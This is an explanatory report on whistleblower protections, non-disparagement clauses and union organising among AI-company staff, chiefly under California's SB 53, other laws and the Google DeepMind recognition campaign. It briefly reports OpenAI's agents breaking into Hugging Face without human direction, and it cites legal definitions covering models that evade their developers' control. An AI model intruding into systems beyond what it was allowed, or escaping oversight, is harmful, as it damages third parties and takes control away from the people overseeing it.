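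The employees want Google to remove the non-disparagement clause from existing contracts. Some coverage calls the clause a non-disclosure agreement, but as far as the reports show, the employees have not asked to be released from their duty of confidentiality. If Google agreed, a researcher could publicly call its military work dangerous but still could not publish an internal test result to prove it.

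Google met part of the demand but did not agree to change existing contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that an executive told staff the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. A spokesperson said new contracts no longer extend the restriction beyond employment. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google also pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns and said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

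The executive's assurance has some legal force, because English courts can hold a party to a clear promise not to enforce a contract term if the other side has relied on it. But the company may be able to withdraw the promise on reasonable notice, and anyone relying on it might first have to prove exactly what the executive said. A signed amendment would avoid both problems. The assurance also doesn't help current Google employees, and new recruits apparently remain bound while they are employed. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest even if a contract forbids them, but it doesn't protect criticism in general.

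If Google does not intend to use the clause against people who leave, it would lose little by deleting it. One of the anonymous employees said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google may have a more mundane reason for keeping the clause, such as reluctance to reopen many individual contracts, but it has not given one publicly. The clause can deter employees even if Google never sues anyone, because few people would want to risk becoming the first defendant.

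### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, a month before the OpenAI dismissals, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards AI systems that could improve themselves, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

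Coxon thought the companies' safety research was not enough to counter the commercial pressure on the people doing it, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He did not claim that the research was fake. He thought researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to make superintelligent AI safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Other employees supported Coxon in an internal chat that the New York Times saw. One felt Coxon had only made public what staff were already saying among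 themselves, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026).

Anthropic is not known to have punished Hubinger or pursued Coxon. A DeepMind employee in Britain with a lifetime clause would have had to consider the risk of a lawsuit before posting the same words. The OpenAI dismissals are much less comparable, because Coxon and Hubinger gave opinions about their companies' conduct and prospects, while OpenAI accused the researchers it dismissed of mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI's staff also express opinions freely, and one of its safety researchers publicly called on AI companies to slow down at about the time Coxon resigned. Nobody has shown how Anthropic would treat an employee who gave an evaluator an internal document without clear permission.

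Much of the organizing happened in private, even at companies that tolerate criticism. Egypt Independent reports that about a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described using encrypted chats and private dinners to plan how to raise awareness of the risks. Some colleagues had urged senior executives to pause development.

### Why AI companies need some secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run the model without its developer's safeguards. If someone published a way to defeat those safeguards, criminals could use it before engineers fixed them. Companies would have less reason to invest in expensive training methods if they expected rivals to copy them. Employees and customers also have private information, and concern about AI risk does not entitle a colleague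 to publish it.

Outside evaluation also depends on confidentiality, because a company is more likely to show an evaluator an unreleased model or an embarrassing incident report if it trusts the evaluator and its own staff not to pass the material on. OpenAI said after the dismissals that its work requires "a high degree of trust". Korbak and colleagues agree that trust is needed, but they want it to allow close and frequent contact with outsiders. They complain that the leak to The Information damaged their negotiations with other companies, so unauthorised disclosure can harm safety work as well as profits.

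Protecting secrets doesn't justify a lifetime ban on criticism, because a confidentiality agreement already covers model weights, training methods and security flaws. A non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and facts that are already public, which mainly protects the company's reputation. A company might fairly object to false accusations, but it can already sue over those for defamation.

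### How to write an exception for risk reports

An employer can protect its secrets and still let employees report dangers, if the contract specifies who may receive what. A basic exception might read:

> The Employee may disclose Confidential Information that the Employee reasonably believes shows a serious risk to public safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law, to (a) the board's safety committee, (b) a competent regulator or (c) an evaluator named in Schedule 1. The Employee must disclose no more than the recipient needs to assess the risk, and must not disclose model weights, passwords or unrelated personal data. The Company must not dismiss or otherwise punish the Employee, or withhold or cancel any shares, because of such a disclosure. This clause overrides every other agreement and policy. The Company must not narrow it without the Employee's written consent, or penalise the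 Employee for refusing.

The words "reasonably believes" protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, but would not protect one who invented a danger. Employees need this protection because they often see only part of the evidence. The phrase about breaking the law fills the gap that the Right to Warn signatories identified. The last sentence is necessary because an at-will employer could otherwise demand consent and dismiss anyone who refused.

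A company and its staff would have to negotiate a definition of "serious risk to public safety", and it would be better to settle it with examples than to leave it to a judge. If the definition covered only catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control, it might exclude Liguori's objection to military contracts. If it covered any harm to anyone, employees could use it to disclose almost any contract they disliked.

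Public disclosure is the hardest part to write. A ban would keep the employee silent even if the board, the regulator and the evaluator all did nothing, but allowing disclosure would mean that one employee could decide to reveal a weakness that attackers would exploit. One compromise would let an employee go public if no recipient had given a reasoned answer within 30 days, or sooner if the danger was immediate. The employee could describe the nature of the risk but not publish the technical details needed to exploit it. This would still fall short of the fourth Right to Warn principle in cases where the public would not believe the warning without those details.

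Routine work with evaluators needs a separate written authorisation, because much of it isn't a report of danger. The authorisation should name the organisation, the kinds of information that staff may share and the manager who can approve exceptions. It should also let the company change the rules only in writing and only for future conduct. An engineer who had followed the old rules could then show the authorisation to an arbitrator. In a dispute like Korbak's, the arbitrator would compare his messages with a text both sides had seen beforehand. The authorisation would not help with an allegation like the one against Wang, which depended on how she came to open an email.

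Even a well-drafted clause would be hard to use if the company could give another reason for dismissing someone. The contract could require the company to give written reasons within a few days and to prove that it would have dismissed the employee even without the disclosure. It should let former employees enforce the clause and state what compensation they would receive, including for unvested shares. It should also say whether a court or a private arbitrator would hear the case, because arbitration might keep the original warning from the public.

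These terms would protect only employees whose contracts included them. Management could leave them out of new contracts, and fewer staff would then be protected as the original employees left.

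## Whistleblower protection under California's SB 53 and other laws

A statute can protect everyone at a company, whatever contract terms management offers new recruits. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects whistleblowers at the largest AI developers by barring these companies from punishing employees for reporting specified kinds of wrongdoing or danger through specified channels.

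SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the means to check their claims. Employees can help with the checking because they may know that a published claim is false.

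### Which companies and employees SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 calculations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Companies have trained bigger models since, so that count is probably out of date.

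Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a general whistleblower law that predates SB 53, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 created new duties for AI companies, so section 1102.5 now also protects employees who report suspected breaches of those duties.

SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights that causes damage and the loss of control of a model that causes injury. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read "covered employee" broadly, to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower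 Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible.

Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Nor are the staff of outside evaluators.

### What employees may report, and to whom

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if it results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

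1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
3. evade the control of its developer or user

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but does not have to be right. Reasonable cause may be hard to show when nobody can calculate the harm in advance. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents.

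OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without human direction. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, but an employee who had predicted this one would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the incident to argue that US law leaves it unclear whether such an employee would be protected. The paper also describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, a child safety concern alone does not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

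The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so this part of the act would not protect an engineer who objected to a lawful Pentagon contract, as Google's Maven petitioners did.

Employees have more scope to report violations. A large developer breaks the law if it misleads the public about its safety practices, fails to report a critical incident within 15 days, or does not follow its own published safety framework. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 therefore makes the voluntary commitments in a safety framework enforceable for as long as they remain in it. Management can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

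Covered employees may make either kind of report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The act does not list journalists or outside evaluators. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) found it unclear which attorney general the act means and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

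### The anonymous channel

Large developers must also provide a way for covered employees to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

This channel gives employees a stronger right to be heard than the hotline OpenAI announced in 2024, because management cannot close it or keep its reports from the board. But the act does not forbid a company from trying to identify who sent a report. If only 30 people may use the channel and only four of them saw a particular test, an executive could probably guess who reported it.

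The act requires only good faith to submit a report through the channel, but to win a retaliation case, an employee must have had "reasonable cause" to believe what they reported. Someone who sincerely reported a weak suspicion could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and, if punished, have no claim under SB 53.

### Proving retaliation and overriding contracts

Suppose a covered employee warns the Attorney General in March, and the company dismisses her in April for a late expenses claim. She must show that her warning more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" (a considerably higher standard) that it would have dismissed her over the expenses anyway. This rule would have helped the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 only if they had also made a report that the act protects.

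An employee who sues for retaliation can ask the court for a temporary order, such as reinstatement, before the case is decided. The judge must consider whether her dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. She can also seek damages under California's existing employment law. The state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the employee's lawsuit is the greater deterrent.

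SB 53 prohibits developers from making or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A company therefore cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop a safety researcher from sending relevant test results to the Attorney General, though it can still use the agreement against a researcher who sends them to a newspaper.

Federal law overrides SB 53, and so does any federal contract that strictly conflicts with it. If a Pentagon contract barred a developer's staff from showing certain test results to state officials, the contract would probably prevail. Management could then limit its employees' rights by agreement with a federal agency, without a vote in the California legislature.

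### Hypothetical: a researcher warns about a lawful release

A researcher at a large AI developer in California tests models for dangerous biological knowledge. She finds that a new model sometimes gives expert-level help with a pathogen. The company's safety framework permits the model's release, its public statements are accurate, and managers plan to launch in a week. She thinks releasing it would be reckless and considers telling the board, a state official, an outside evaluator or a reporter.

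Her protection depends on what she fears. In one version of the case, she reasonably believes that the model could contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people. In another, she fears that fraudsters will use it to steal from thousands of people in separate, smaller crimes. In a third, the company has also told the public that its tests found nothing dangerous, so the release is no longer entirely lawful.

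| She tells | Possible mass-casualty attack | Many smaller frauds | False public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Probably protected | Not protected | Probably protected |
| The state Attorney General | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Another state agency | Not clearly protected | Not protected | Protected by the general law |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
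| A reporter | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 would probably protect her report to the board, but it does not name directors among the recipients. She would have to argue that they are people "with authority over" her, which seems reasonable, since they oversee the whole company. The anonymous channel would also bring her report to the directors, but perhaps not until the next quarter, when the model would already have been on sale for weeks.

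An employee's choice of state official matters because SB 53 requires companies to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services but does not list that office as a recipient for employees' warnings about dangers that break no law. She can safely report a violation of law to that office. She would need the company's permission to discuss a test with an outside evaluator, even though the evaluator may understand it better than anyone in government. She would have no explicit protection for talking to a reporter, even if people were in immediate danger.

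These answers come from the wording of the statutes. A court might read "covered employee" or "authority" differently.

### Use of the law since January 2026

California has not published any figures on employee reports. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly summary that combines the reports and removes names. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never learn which warnings employees made or what officials did about them.

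No retaliation case under SB 53 appears to have become public. The closest is a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, filed in a California court in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI did not immediately comment. Kim was dismissed in September 2025, before SB 53 came into force.

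Kim's complaint shows how employees relying on the older law have to connect safety concerns to lawbreaking. He says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including spreading weapons of mass destruction. A few months later, he could have relied on the danger itself under SB 53, if he was a covered employee, had reasonable grounds for his concern, and the danger met the act's threshold.

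### The EU, New York, Illinois and Congress

Other governments protect different warnings, and some of their protections depend on general employment laws that predate the new AI acts.

| Law | What an employee may report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | Protection since 2 August 2026, through national laws |
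| New York's general whistleblower law, alongside the RAISE Act | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force, with the RAISE Act to follow on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's general whistleblower law, alongside SB 315 | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public | In force, with SB 315 to follow at the start of 2027 |
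| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | A proposal, with no enactment reported |

The EU has the most complete reporting channel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of a general-purpose model can write to the EU's AI Office anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers. It should report back on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

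Legal protection against retaliation came later than the tool. It covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though some member states may be slow to apply it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects an employee who goes to the press if the authorities have not acted in time or the public is in imminent danger. But it covers only breaches of EU law, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, says the directive's protection is for people whose contracts are governed by EU law. A researcher in San Francisco could use the tool but would have to rely on the AI Office's confidentiality. So would most of DeepMind's staff in London, who are covered by British law instead of the directive.

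New York legislators removed the whistleblower section from an early draft of the RAISE Act, partly because the state's general law already covered the subject. That law is broader than SB 53 in that it protects contractors and has no threshold of 50 casualties. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. Employees must usually try to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. Illinois amended its general law in 2024 to cover public dangers as well as illegality, effective January 2025, and employees there will be able to report breaches of SB 315. But most of the leading AI companies' researchers work in California and could not normally choose the New York or Illinois rules.

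The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would give current and former employees and contractors of AI companies the same federal protection. They could report to a superior, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the employee into private arbitration first. SB 53 has no comparable rule on arbitration.

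The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee might have to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who campaign for whistleblowers and support the bill, warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They also want the bill to protect outside evaluators and disclosures to the public when other channels have failed.

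Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A House discussion draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so employees in California could gain a federal right but lose a state one, depending on the final wording. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

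### What happened to whistleblowers in other industries

The proposed federal law borrows its procedure from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Under both, an employee complains to the Department of Labor and may go to court if the department has not decided within 180 days. Both also use the same rules of proof, which are close to those in SB 53. Experience with corporate fraud is therefore the best available evidence of how such laws work, though many AI dangers, unlike fraud, are legal.

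*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had brought each one to light. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Among employees whose names were public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Those are the employees' own allegations, and people who stayed anonymous may have fared better. Even so, the figure explains why a researcher at an AI company might hesitate to report wrongdoing.

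Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to improve those odds. Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. These rates leave out settlements, which will have paid some employees, and some of the losing claims were presumably weak. But Moberly found that officials had misapplied the rules of proof and often rejected cases on legal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without deciding whether the employer had retaliated.

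Many federal whistleblower complaints failed because the law defined its terms narrowly. Gitau and colleagues cite a 2010 Senate press release according to which the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed parent company. Congress amended the law that year to include subsidiaries. SB 53's term "covered employee" could cause the same problem in California until a court or the legislature clarifies it.

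Rewards have a better record. Since 2011 the SEC has offered whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. The number of recipients is small compared with the nearly 25,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2024 alone, though two people sent more than half of those tips.

There is also some evidence that rewards prevent fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), compared companies newly exposed to the SEC programme with companies already covered by state reward laws. The programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12% to 22%. The law that created it also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the rewards may not explain the whole reduction.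 Dyck and colleagues found a similar pattern in healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere.

Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill offers whistleblowers a reward, and copying the SEC's reward program would be difficult. The SEC pays whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty, so a similar program would pay nothing for reporting a release that was dangerous but lawful. Even for a violation, the SEC's top rate of 30% would yield at most $300,000 under SB 53's maximum penalty, while a researcher who loses her job might forfeit $5 million in unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues want the Senate bill to mention shares explicitly, because courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested ones.

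Financial whistleblower laws already protect some AI employees. Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees who report shareholder fraud at publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic as well as Google. If either company misled investors about the safety of its models, an employee could report that as a financial matter without proving a risk to life.

### Publishing internal whistleblowing policies

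Most employees raise a concern inside the company first. About three quarters of people who received SEC whistleblower awards had done so. AIWI therefore began a campaign in July 2025 asking AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and, as a further step, data on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Some employees had told the organisers that they did not know their company's procedure and felt uncomfortable asking about it.

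OpenAI was then the only one of the six companies in the campaign with a public policy, which it released after the 2024 dispute over its exit agreements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had no public policy in November 2025 but planned to share more. It has since published one. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments when AIWI reported on Anthropic's decision. None of the six had released data on outcomes, according to the scorecard in AIWI's *AI Companies*. One company, which The Information does not name, sent the campaign's organisers a cease-and-desist letter.

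When companies publish their policies for raising concerns, job candidates can compare employers and outsiders can find weak points. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, has a category for AI safety concerns, but it tells contract workers to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. That could slow down a contractor who finds a serious but less urgent problem while testing a model. SB 53 does not protect such contractors either.

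A published whistleblowing policy is still a voluntary commitment. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their wider policies or the results. Data on outcomes would be more useful than the policies. For example, a company that received 40 safety reports in a year and changed nothing would need to explain why. A low number of reports would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that staff had few concerns or that they were afraid to report them.

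### What happens after a report

If the researcher in the hypothetical tells the Attorney General about a lawful release, the company can still go ahead with it. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Officials may pass her report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, who might pressure the company or write a stricter law, but that would probably take longer than a week.

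The EU can do more. The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act in August 2026, and the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it if it refuses. An employee's evidence could lead to such a request, but officials would decide whether to make it, and the employee would have no right to take part in that decision.

None of these laws gives employees a vote on a release, a contract or a training run. New York's comes closest to giving them some control over their own participation, because it also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. Their employer cannot lawfully punish them for refusing, but it can give the work to a colleague.

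## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Union recognition, unlike whistleblower laws, gives employees a right to negotiate with management as a group. When an employer recognises a union, voluntarily or by legal order, it accepts that the union bargains for a defined group of workers. Staff at Google DeepMind in London have sought recognition since May 2026, mainly because they want limits on the military use of their work. British law could force Google to bargain with them, but only over pay, hours and holidays.

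### From the members' vote to the November application

The union drive began after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By early May 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition, with 98% of those voting in favour, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was true in the sense that the staff as a whole had not voted.

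On 5 May the employees asked Google to recognise the CWU and Unite, another large British union. The CWU said the employees wanted Israel and the US military to stop using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). They also wanted an independent ethics oversight body and a "right of moral refusal", which would let individuals decline certain projects.

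Google rejected the request for union recognition two weeks later but offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that under British rules this opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, and delayed any move to compel recognition. The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED that management had sent human resources and labour relations staff, who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google spokesman Tom Hewett said the company had acted in good faith from the outset.

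On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. The same day, the organisers emailed all UK staff, urging them to vote in a ballot that the organisers expected within months. On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) still described the vote as upcoming and gave no date. There is no report that the CAC has ordered a ballot.

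The committee's normal timetable makes an order by that date unlikely. The committee has ten working days to decide whether to accept an application. The two sides then have 20 to agree which workers the union would represent, and if they can't agree, the committee has up to ten more to decide. A ballot then requires ten days' notice and up to 20 days for voting. If Google and the unions used all of this time and the committee granted no extensions, voting would end around late February 2027.

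### Who would be in the group

Reports also differ on how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny reports about 1,000 people, in product-focused roles, and the CWU reports "over 1,000". Steinhorn gives 1,200 but uses the same number for the whole London office, so that figure may include people outside the proposed group. Google had to send the committee a list of everyone in the group within five working days of hearing about the application, and that list should show the exact number.

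Google can still argue that the unions have defined the group wrongly. Such disputes are fairly common. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff went to the committee because they and their formal employer could not agree whether to include managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The committee considers both sides' views and the workers' locations, among other things, but gives priority to whether the group is compatible with effective management.

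An application can fail if the committee enlarges the group of workers it covers. If the unions had 150 members in a group of 1,200, their share would be 12.5%, above the 10% the law requires. If the committee enlarged the group to 2,000 and none of the added people were members, the share would fall to 7.5% and the application would fail.

### Thresholds and a worked ballot

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win. Since 6 April 2026, unions have not had to show in advance that most of the group is likely to support them, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The Act also abolished a rule that at least 40% of the whole group, not just of those who voted, had to vote yes. The committee's *Statutory Recognition*, its guide for applications made since 30 October 2026, sets out the remaining requirements.

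| Requirement | Group of 1,000 | Group of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Union members needed for the committee to accept the application (10%) | 100 | 120 |
| Union members needed for recognition without a ballot (more than half) | 501 | 601 |
| Yes votes needed if half the group votes | 251 | 301 |
| Yes votes needed if everybody votes | 501 | 601 |
| Minimum yes votes under the abolished 40% rule | 400 | 480 |

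Suppose 700 people in a group of 1,200 vote, 360 for the union and 340 against. The union wins, although only 30% of the group voted for it. Before April 2026 it would have lost, because it would have needed 480 votes, or 40% of the group. Union supporters told Steinhorn they hope more than half the office will vote and most of those voters will favour the union.

Google could not change the result of the vote by hiring, because people who join after the application date cannot vote. Once the committee accepts the application, neither side may threaten or bribe workers to influence the vote. If Google dismissed a union official to influence it, the committee could declare the unions recognised without a ballot. These rules protect workers much more strongly than at-will employees are protected in the United States.

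If the unions lost, they could not apply again for substantially the same group for three years. The same bar applies if they withdraw after the Central Arbitration Committee has accepted the application. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records that the two unions had already made an application involving Google UK, so the committee must also check whether that earlier case rules this one out. The process can also be slow. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and more than a year later the committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to recognition.

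In November 2026 Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to seek access to workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026). Such agreements last at most two years, according to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Access does not give Prospect a right to bargain. But if Google had recognised Prospect for even one worker in the group before the day of the application, the committee would have had to reject the application from the CWU and Unite. There is no sign that Google has tried this.

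### Google's objections and the employees who oppose the union

Google has not publicly argued against its staff having a union. Hewett told WIRED that the company respects their right to make an informed decision and has listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". The two anonymous employees Steinhorn interviewed said that management first suggested that unions were undemocratic, then argued that a union could negotiate only over matters such as pay and hours, not over which technologies staff work on. Both employees support the union, so management might describe its case differently.

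Neither Bot Mutiny nor Steinhorn quotes an employee who opposes the union, so the strength of the opposition is hard to judge. Some opponents probably support Google's military work, or at least do not want a union to campaign against it on their behalf. Others may expect to do better by negotiating their own pay, as the most sought-after researchers already do. A recognised union would bargain for everyone in the group, including people who had voted against it or never joined.

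A majority for recognition at DeepMind is far from certain. The 98% result came from union members, who were always likely to want recognition, so it does not show what non-members think. Staff at the video game company Rockstar voted against a recognition deal in November 2026 (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*).

### What Google would have to negotiate

When Google refused union recognition in May, it described the request as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). That description is largely right about the law, which provides for bargaining on those three subjects. For that reason, Unite the Union asked for exactly the same three in an earlier petition covering Google's British workforce, *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google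 UK*.

If the unions win and the two sides cannot agree on how to negotiate, the committee sets a procedure that a court can enforce. Google would have to follow it, and could be in contempt if it ignored a court order to do so. But Google would not have to agree to anything, and could reject a pay claim after considering it at every required meeting.

Recognition also lets a union request the information it needs for bargaining and apply to the committee for an order if the employer refuses, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). This would help with pay, but probably not with a Pentagon contract, because British law exempts information that would harm national security if disclosed or that somebody gave the employer in confidence.

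### Winning ethical terms by agreement

The two sides may add any subject they like to the three compulsory subjects. Britain's legal definition of collective bargaining includes the allocation of work and matters of discipline, so a right to refuse certain projects would fit easily into a voluntary agreement. The unions might get this right by giving up something else, for example by accepting a 3% pay rise instead of 5%. Google might also agree to it to keep researchers it could not easily replace.

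A strike would put more pressure on Google, but its purpose would affect whether it was lawful. British law protects unions from being sued over a strike only if it concerns a trade dispute, meaning one mainly about employment matters such as terms and conditions or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union had threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting a football final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse to work on such broadcasts.

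DeepMind's staff could follow that suggestion by striking for a right of refusal instead of for the cancellation of a contract. They would still face some legal risk. In *Universe Tankships* (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into an employment dispute merely by demanding that the employer write the union's wishes into workers' contracts. But a right to refuse concerns employees' own duties more directly than a ban on sales to armies does, so it should be easier to defend.

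Even if Google signed an agreement, it might not be enforceable. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not a binding contract unless it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be one. Individual terms can still become binding as part of each employee's contract, but only if they are suitable for inclusion in it. In *Kaur v MG Rover* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a car maker's promise to its unions of no compulsory redundancies was not part of an employee's contract. A court would probably treat a promise to sell nothing to armies the same way.

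| What staff want | Must Google negotiate if the unions win? | Who could enforce it if Google agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Better pay, hours or holidays | Yes | Usually each employee, through their own contract |
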